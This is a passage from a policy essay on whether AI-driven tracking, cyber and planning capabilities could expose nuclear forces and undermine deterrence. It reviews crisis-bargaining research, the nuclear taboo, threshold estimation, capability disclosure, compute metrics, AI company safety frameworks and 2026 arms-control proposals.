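Ukraine's drone attack on Russian bombers is good evidence that losing nuclear-capable aircraft does not automatically lead to nuclear war. But Russia's ability to retaliate was never in danger, because it also had hundreds of missiles on land and in submarines. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russia did not have to fear a Ukrainian nuclear strike on its remaining nuclear forces. If American drones had destroyed the same bombers during a crisis, Russian leaders would have had to consider whether a disarming strike had begun.

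### Whether nuclear superiority wins crises

A state with an advantage might use it to win disputes without attacking. Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, found that the side with more nuclear weapons was more likely to win crises between nuclear-armed states. He argues that superiority strengthens resolve, because a state that expects to suffer less in a nuclear war can run a greater risk of one. *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, a chapter using a dataset of the same size, estimates that superior states are over ten times more likely to achieve their basic goals.

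By contrast, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013) found in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* that nuclear states were no more successful than others at making compellent threats, in which one state demands that another change the status quo. They argue that nuclear weapons are poor tools for seizing territory, and that using them as punishment would have consequences too damaging for a state to accept unless its survival were at stake.

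*Compelling with the Bomb* (Downes and Glaser, 2024) argues that both sides of the debate claim too much. It also discusses an earlier study by Beardsley and Asal, which found that a nuclear monopoly helps but that much or all of the advantage disappears when both states have nuclear weapons. The table shows how much less evidence remains when researchers count only explicit or tacit nuclear threats.

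| Study | What it counts | Number of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Beardsley and Asal | Pairs of opponents in crises with at least one nuclear state | 79 pairs in 36 crises |
| Kroenig | Pairs of opponents in crises where both sides have nuclear weapons | 52 pairs in 20 crises |
| Sechser and Fuhrmann | Military threats that demand a change | More than 200, about 50 of them by nuclear states |
| Downes and Glaser | Such demands backed by a nuclear threat | 10 |

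Kroenig's 52 pairs come from only 20 crises, so they are not 52 independent tests. Downes and Glaser find that nuclear weapons were irrelevant in the vast majority of crises in datasets like his. Among the ten threats they consider, they count three plausible successes: the United States against Japan in 1945, the Soviet Union against China in 1969, and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, in which both sides gained something. If these ten were a random sample, the true success rate could be from about 7% to 65%.

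States also choose which crises to enter, so crisis data can understate the value of nuclear superiority. Suppose a superior state makes 100 demands, and in 80 cases the weaker side cares little and gives way. In the other 20 it resists, and the superior state wins ten. Data on crises would cover only those 20 cases and show a 50% success rate, although the superior state got its way 90 times. *The disadvantage of nuclear superiority* (2023) finds a pattern consistent with this, in which the link between superiority and victory weakens as the gap between arsenals grows. A much weaker state that still enters a crisis probably cares a lot about the outcome.

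Reviewers in H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15* raised further problems with Sechser and Fuhrmann's later book. Ambitious or threatened states are more likely to build nuclear weapons, which could bias the comparison. Some results may also depend on arbitrary choices, such as which country counts as the challenger in the Cuban missile crisis.

The most serious weakness of these studies for judging AI is that they measure superiority by arsenal size. As *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* points out, arsenal size is a poor guide to which side can find and surprise the other's weapons. A state with 500 warheads and excellent tracking could be in a stronger position than one with 5,000 and no tracking, but a warhead count would rank it lower. These studies are therefore weak evidence about what would happen if AI exposed a rival's forces.

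Downes and Glaser distinguish nuclear threats that the target anticipated from those that take it by surprise. When a state enters a crisis knowing the nuclear balance, the balance does not predict who wins, because states that feared it have already backed down. A large nuclear advantage should help when the threat is a surprise, because the target has not taken it into account. A government that proved in the middle of a crisis that its AI had found the rival's launchers would be making a surprise threat. The main precedent for such a threat is the case of Japan in 1945, but Japan had no nuclear weapons, so the case is a poor guide to how a peer would react.

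### The nuclear taboo

Some leaders might refuse to launch a nuclear attack even if they were certain to escape retaliation. *The Nuclear Taboo* (Tannenwald, 2007) argues that a shared belief that using nuclear weapons is wrong has restrained the United States since 1945. The US did not use them in Vietnam, for example, although North Vietnam had none. Fear of the Soviet and Chinese reaction, or a lack of suitable targets, could also explain this.

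The taboo gives governments a reason not to attack that remains even when technology for finding weapons improves. But a government that fears being struck first may still attack, like the leader in the earlier example who regards even a fully successful strike as a disaster. A strong taboo is therefore better at preventing calculated attacks than attacks made out of fear.

The nuclear taboo may also be weaker than it looks. *Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino, 2013) found in a survey experiment that many more Americans preferred a nuclear strike on a terrorist target when it was described as more effective than a conventional one. Survey respondents don't face the consequences of their answers, and a president would face more pressure to hold back, including from allies. Still, the result suggests that some of the public's reluctance depends on whether the weapons seem useful.

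Other technologies could make the taboo less relevant. Lieber and Press argue that accurate, low-yield warheads could destroy many nuclear targets with almost no fallout, which would greatly reduce deaths. Ludvik finds that governments that considered attacking a rival's arsenal in past crises tended to prefer conventional weapons. If AI let an attacker disable launchers with drones or cyberattacks, the attacker might not have to break the taboo. The victim could still retaliate with any nuclear weapons it had left.

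### Two readings of the record

The more reassuring reading is that leaders need much more than a technical opportunity before they attack, because states have repeatedly been able to destroy much of a rival's force and have not done so. The best support comes from Ludvik, who finds that no crisis between a small nuclear power and a great power capable of a first strike has ended in a disarming strike, even though stronger states considered one. He attributes this mainly to conventional deterrence, and partly to alliances, norms and geography. These cases matter because the weaker side's arsenal was often far easier to destroy than Russia's or China's is now.

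The record is too short to show that such attacks are very unlikely. Even if each of the three American cases had carried a 30% chance of a first strike, there would have been about a one-in-three chance of no strike in any of them. The United States also had little reason to attack in any of these cases. Khrushchev backed down in 1961, and the later cases never led to a direct war between the superpowers in which striking first might have looked like the lesser evil.

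The other reading is that these advantages were never complete or trusted enough to show what happens beyond a real threshold. This is right about the cases between peers. Kaysen's raid would probably have missed some missiles, the submarine hunters could not destroy Soviet silos, and the 2006 claim rested on a model. None offered anything near the 99% chance of success calculated earlier for calm conditions, so AI that found nearly every weapon would create a situation with no close precedent.

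This history gives reason to doubt that leaders would readily trust such a system. By September 1961 the United States had satellite photographs of the Soviet Union, and its targets were fixed bases and missile sites. The general who would have commanded the attack still did not believe the resulting count. An AI system's claim to have found a hundred moving vehicles would be harder to check.

Partial advantages have had a clearer effect on the weaker side. The Soviet Union moved its submarines into protected waters, and China later built many more missiles, though its motives remain uncertain. Both changes took years, and a sudden advance in software might not leave that much time.

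## Whether the thresholds can be located in advance

The Soviet Union had years to move its submarines into safer waters. A country facing a sudden advance in software would have to start protecting its forces before the software worked, so it would need to know roughly how good the software had to be to threaten them.

### Why governments want an early estimate

Weapons take so long to build that a government cannot wait for proof. Suppose an attacker faces 100 launchers, its miss rate halves every year, and it would strike once it was 99% sure that no more than five would survive. By the earlier calculation, its miss rate would have to fall to about one launcher in 55 before it struck. A defender that needs five years to build new submarines would have to order them while the attacker would still miss 58% of the launchers, when few people would consider the threat urgent.

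Pruet and colleagues worry that uncertainty about AI may have produced "a period of false stability", because costly preparations seem premature while experts disagree. They point out that much of the debate is now over whether far more capable AI will arrive in two years or ten, and that institutions change too slowly for the difference to matter much.

Cryptographers got useful warning of one threshold. In 1994 Peter Shor published an algorithm that would let a large quantum computer break widely used encryption, although no such computer existed. In 2016 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology announced a competition to develop encryption that could resist quantum computers. It has urged organisations to switch to the new encryption as soon as possible, because an enemy can store encrypted messages now and read them later.

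Analysts can use physics to make similar calculations for parts of a first strike, such as how far away a given sonar can detect a submarine or how many satellites it takes to cover a missile field. Four other features of the problem are harder to calculate.

### Four obstacles

A threshold moves whenever the opponent changes its defences. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) reports that after a spy ring told Moscow that the Americans could track its missile submarines, the United States took years to recover some of the tracking ability it lost. Any estimate of the threshold made before the leak would have been out of date, even though American sonar was no worse.

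A defender can avoid part of this problem by testing its own forces, because it knows its own countermeasures. A navy can send its attack submarines to hunt its own missile submarines, and an army can have a team search commercial satellite images for its launchers. If the team finds twice as many each year, the government learns that its forces are becoming easier to find, even if it knows nothing about its rival's equipment. The rival may still be better at searching than the team.

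According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, a network for tracking submarines would need better batteries and smaller electronics as well as better AI. Suppose a strike depends on five advances, each with an even chance of arriving by 2035. If the advances are independent, the chance of getting all five by then is about 3%. If AI-accelerated research would deliver either all of them or none, the chance is 50%.

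Analysts can watch whichever required advance seems furthest away. For example, superconducting magnetic sensors are very sensitive, but they need extreme cooling, which makes them hard to use at sea. Pruet and colleagues report that AI shows promise in the search for superconductors that work at higher temperatures, though nobody had confirmed a breakthrough when they wrote. A navy that considered cooling the main obstacle would follow that research closely. This approach fails if the attacker finds a method that does not need the advance they are watching.

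Some of the data needed to locate a threshold is secret. East German intelligence sources alleged that in the early 1980s the United States had a programme called CANOPY WING for interfering with Soviet command systems, including those that controlled nuclear forces. An outsider estimating how well Soviet command would survive an attack would not have known about it.

Officials with access to secrets can locate the thresholds better than outsiders, but Green and Long warn that even they rarely see everything. The US government restricts access to its most sensitive programmes so tightly that very few people know about all of them. In classified war games, players may have to assume that a secret capability works without learning what it is. A government could therefore fail to notice that several of its own programmes together threatened a rival's deterrent. Green and Long recommend a single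 oversight committee with full-time staff and broad access.

The threshold depends partly on how much retaliation a leader would tolerate, which no sensor can measure. If an attacker faces 100 launchers and its miss rate halves every year, it can be 99% sure of destroying at least 95 of them seven and a half years before it can be 99% sure of destroying them all. Analysts can give leaders both dates and let them choose, but a defender still has to guess its rival's tolerance, which could change during a crisis.

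In his article on strategic stability, Michael Horowitz says it is too early to make even a weak empirical claim about how AI will affect it. This is fair for the overall effect, but governments can at least estimate a range for the threshold at individual steps, such as detecting a submarine or recognising a launcher. A range is enough to decide whether to order more decoys.

### When states reveal secret capabilities

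Much of the best evidence will stay secret because publishing it would destroy its value. Green and Long describe the choice facing a government that can find its rival's submarines. If it says nothing, the rival has no reason to make concessions. If it claims this ability without proof, the rival may not believe it. If it proves the claim, the rival learns which weaknesses to fix.

Earlier scholars mostly concluded that states have little reason to reveal secret military capabilities. Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, argue that a long peacetime rivalry can make revealing them worthwhile, depending on whether the state has other ways to do the same job and whether the rival is likely to respond effectively.

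A rough formula shows how these two considerations work together. Let G be the political gain from revealing the capability and W its value in a war. Let w be the chance of war, a the chance that the rival would counter the capability after learning of it, and u the share of its value that the owner could not replace. Revealing it is worthwhile if

G > w × a × u × W.

Suppose W is 100, the chance of war is 10% and the rival has an 80% chance of finding a countermeasure. The political gain has to exceed 8 if the capability is irreplaceable, but only 2 if other methods could replace three-quarters of it.

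Two Cold War decisions fit this account. The United States did not reveal CANOPY WING, apparently because the Soviet Union could have fixed the weaknesses fairly easily. But after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the Reagan administration revealed that it had intercepted Soviet air defence radio traffic. The intercepts exposed Soviet lies, the United States had other ways of listening, and the Soviet air defence bureaucracy was likely to resist expensive changes.

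*Conceal or Reveal?* tests Green and Long's predictions mainly with a long case study of American anti-submarine warfare, and reports that the case confirms them. But one rivalry is a narrow basis for a general rule, and much of its record is still classified. The Center for Naval Analyses' *U.S. Declaratory Policy on Soviet SSBN Security, 1970 to 1985* (1986) adds some support, concluding that official American statements since 1970 would lead a reasonable analyst to infer that Soviet missile submarines were targets. Washington could thus signal that it intended to target the submarines without revealing how well it could do so.

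A state can also reveal what a weapon does while hiding how it works. In the 1980s the United States apparently let Moscow learn that stealth aircraft were effective but fed it misleading technical information. A 1988 CIA assessment found no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter stealth aircraft. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, argues that revealing and concealing are therefore matters of degree. He adds that secrecy can also make a weapon less effective, because forces that never practise with it in realistic conditions may use it badly.

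It would be difficult to put pressure on a rival by demonstrating AI that tracks launchers. Suppose the United States showed Chinese leaders the exact positions of 20 launchers. The leaders would have good reason to fear for the rest, but they could order radio silence and new routes within hours without knowing how the system worked. The demonstration would put pressure on China only as long as those measures failed, and it might also persuade Chinese leaders that an attack was close.

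Green and Long's reasoning implies that governments will try hardest to hide software that exploits a flaw the rival could easily fix. Large missile defences are hard to hide and slow to counter, so governments have more reason to advertise them. A rival's silence is therefore weak evidence that its AI cannot find launchers or enter command networks, and an announcement may be partly a bluff.

### Two measures of national computing capacity

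Pruet and colleagues propose two figures that governments could track without access to military secrets. National Inference Compute is the rate at which a country can keep producing AI output of a given quality, measured, for example, in tokens, the short pieces of text that language models generate. Compute Mobilization Latency is the time between a government's decision to use the country's computers for a national purpose and that capacity being ready.

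Figures for daily output and mobilisation time are more useful together. Suppose one country can produce ten units a day but needs 20 days to mobilise, while its rival can produce three units a day and needs two days. In a two-week crisis, the first country produces nothing and the rival produces 36 units. The first country's total output catches up only after almost 28 days.

Outsiders could estimate National Inference Compute from a country's chip count and electricity supply. But a more efficient model could double the country's output overnight without any visible change. And a country could produce huge amounts of ordinary output without having a model that interprets sonar well. The measure would also need a rule for computers that a company from one country runs in another.

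Compute Mobilization Latency would show whether a government can use its private data centres in an emergency, but not whether it has the right data or enough staff with security clearances to use the results. The surest way to measure it would be a full exercise, which a rival might mistake for preparation for war. The latency also matters little for work that takes years, such as designing a sensor or studying where launchers drive.

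Both figures measure what a country puts into AI and leave out the opponent's defences, so neither can show that deterrence is about to fail. They would be most useful for judging which country could greatly accelerate military research. Even that use depends on whether ten times the computing power produces discoveries at a decisively faster pace, which Pruet and colleagues leave open. If tracking launchers takes only a small part of a country's capacity, a large gap in computing would be weak evidence about whether the launchers are safe.

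### Thresholds in AI companies' safety frameworks

AI companies already set capability thresholds, but for other dangers. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets them for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI that improves itself. It also lists five areas for further research. One of these concerns models that would help someone create or obtain a nuclear or radiological threat undetected. Neither list covers a model that would help one nuclear power disarm another. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which deals with legal requirements such as the EU's AI Act, covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

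The company's criteria help explain the omission. A danger qualifies for a threshold only if it is plausible, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy, and if the company can measure the relevant capability. A nuclear war would easily count as severe, since the bar is thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But a company that tests a model in a data centre cannot measure how well an armed force would use it against hidden launchers.

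The cybersecurity threshold comes closest to measuring a threat to deterrence. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on 1 September 2026 that the Astra model had reached the highest level, Critical. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. This is good evidence that tools for attacking command networks are improving, but not that anyone could prevent Russia or China from retaliating. Their ability to retaliate also depends on isolated networks, buried cables and orders that commanders already hold.

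OpenAI is rewriting the framework, so it may yet add a category for nuclear stability (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). It would probably need a government's help to do so. The framework already says that the company would consult the US government about nuclear threats, partly because of classified information. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have their own frameworks, so OpenAI's omission does not prove a gap across the industry.

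### What to watch on each route

Governments could combine several indicators instead of relying on one test.

| Route | Indicator | Who could measure it | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile missiles | Share of launchers that a search team finds and keeps track of in blind tests | The defender, using its own launchers | The rival may search better than the team, or crews may behave differently in war |
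| Submarines | Range at which sensors detect a slow, deep submarine, and the number of sensors at sea | Navies for range; rivals and outside experts for large deployments | Results from one sea or season may not apply to another |
| Command | Time needed to deliver an order while a test team attacks the network | Each nuclear state, on its own systems | The team may miss a flaw that every route shares |
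| Missile defence | Number of interceptors, and their success against realistic decoys | The defending government; rivals can count interceptors and watch flight tests | The rival's real decoys may be better than those in the tests |
| Planning | Number of steps a system predicts correctly against people trying to mislead it | Armed forces and independent evaluators | Players in a war game do not risk their own cities |
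| Research speed | Time from first design to working equipment, compared with similar past projects | Governments and military contractors | Fast software projects may say little about sea trials, and secret projects are missing |

Missile defence and large sensor networks are the easiest capabilities for outsiders to observe, and they take the longest to build. Outsiders have the most difficulty observing tracking software and intrusions into command networks, which could improve fastest. The defender's tests of its own forces matter most for these two capabilities, because the tests do not depend on what the rival reveals.

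An indicator with such large errors should trigger only responses that would do little harm if it were wrong. A defender whose search team suddenly finds more of its own launchers can change their routes, buy decoys and send another submarine to sea. If the result was a fluke, those steps waste some money, but sabotaging a rival's data centre on the same evidence could start a war.

### Proposals for dialogue and limits in 2026

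The best-known appeal of the year came from Nobel laureates and other experts who met at the Vatican from 14 to 16 July (Clarke, *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*, 2026). Their Rome Declaration, *Humanity at the Threshold* (Global Nobel Laureates Assembly, 2026), calls for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems. It also asks nuclear states to move away from launch on warning, give leaders more time to decide, and check how easily AI could manipulate their forces. It urges governments and companies to use verification and shared evaluations to make a coordinated slowdown of advanced AI possible.

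Agreeing on terms would be difficult. Pugwash's *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War* (2026) says participants repeatedly raised the problem of defining meaningful human control when AI affects the information people receive. Arms Control Today's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) notes that governments increasingly accept that people must authorise any nuclear launch, but have no agreed definitions or ways to hold each other to account. It proposes a formal commitment and technical talks on automated "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation.

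These measures would reduce the danger of a mistaken launch but do much less to stop AI from exposing a rival's weapons. A country could keep people in charge of every launch decision and still use AI to find submarines. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, report that AI for nuclear operations is a lower priority at the Pentagon, which is concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. Using AI for planning and intelligence analysis is closer to the thresholds for a disarming strike than any use of it in a launch system. The Rome Declaration calls for restraint in AI's "most destabilizing applications" but does not list them.

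Perry World House, which Horowitz directs, is starting a project to find agreements on AI and nuclear weapons that the United States, China and other nuclear powers might accept. It argues that governments may find it easier to cooperate on AI than to revive traditional arms control, which has stalled since New START expired. It also argues that fast progress in AI is a smaller obstacle than it seems, because armed forces adopt new technology slowly, so an agreement would have years to take effect. This is reasonable for new equipment and doctrine, but less so for an intelligence agency that only has to update software it already uses.

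Perry World House also sees an advantage in AI's commercial origins, because companies publish some of their standards and testing methods, which an agreement could cite without exposing a classified programme. Horowitz has separately suggested an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the Cold War agreement on incidents at sea, under which countries would share information about the autonomous military systems they deploy.

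OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, calls for shared safety standards and for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. In another policy statement, OpenAI says it will advocate compatible international approaches to measuring capabilities and deciding when to slow or stop development. A general slowdown would give every country more time to protect its forces, but a limit on how far AI surpasses people would not necessarily stop one country's AI from surpassing another's.

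Any limit on capability also needs verification, which is much harder for software than for equipment. Suppose an agreement bans sensor networks for tracking submarines, and inspectors have a 1% chance of finding any given sensor, independent of the others. If a useful network needs 400 sensors, the inspectors have a 98% chance of finding at least one. If the agreement instead bans a tracking program that can run in a single data centre, and the inspectors are no more likely to find it than to find one sensor, their chance of detecting the violation is only 1%.

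A country that shared evidence that its launchers were safe would have to show how it hides them. Rivals could more safely compare their methods for testing AI, or tell each other how they guard against false alarms. The reviews that the Rome Declaration recommends require no exchange, because each country can look for and repair weaknesses in its own command system without trusting anyone else.
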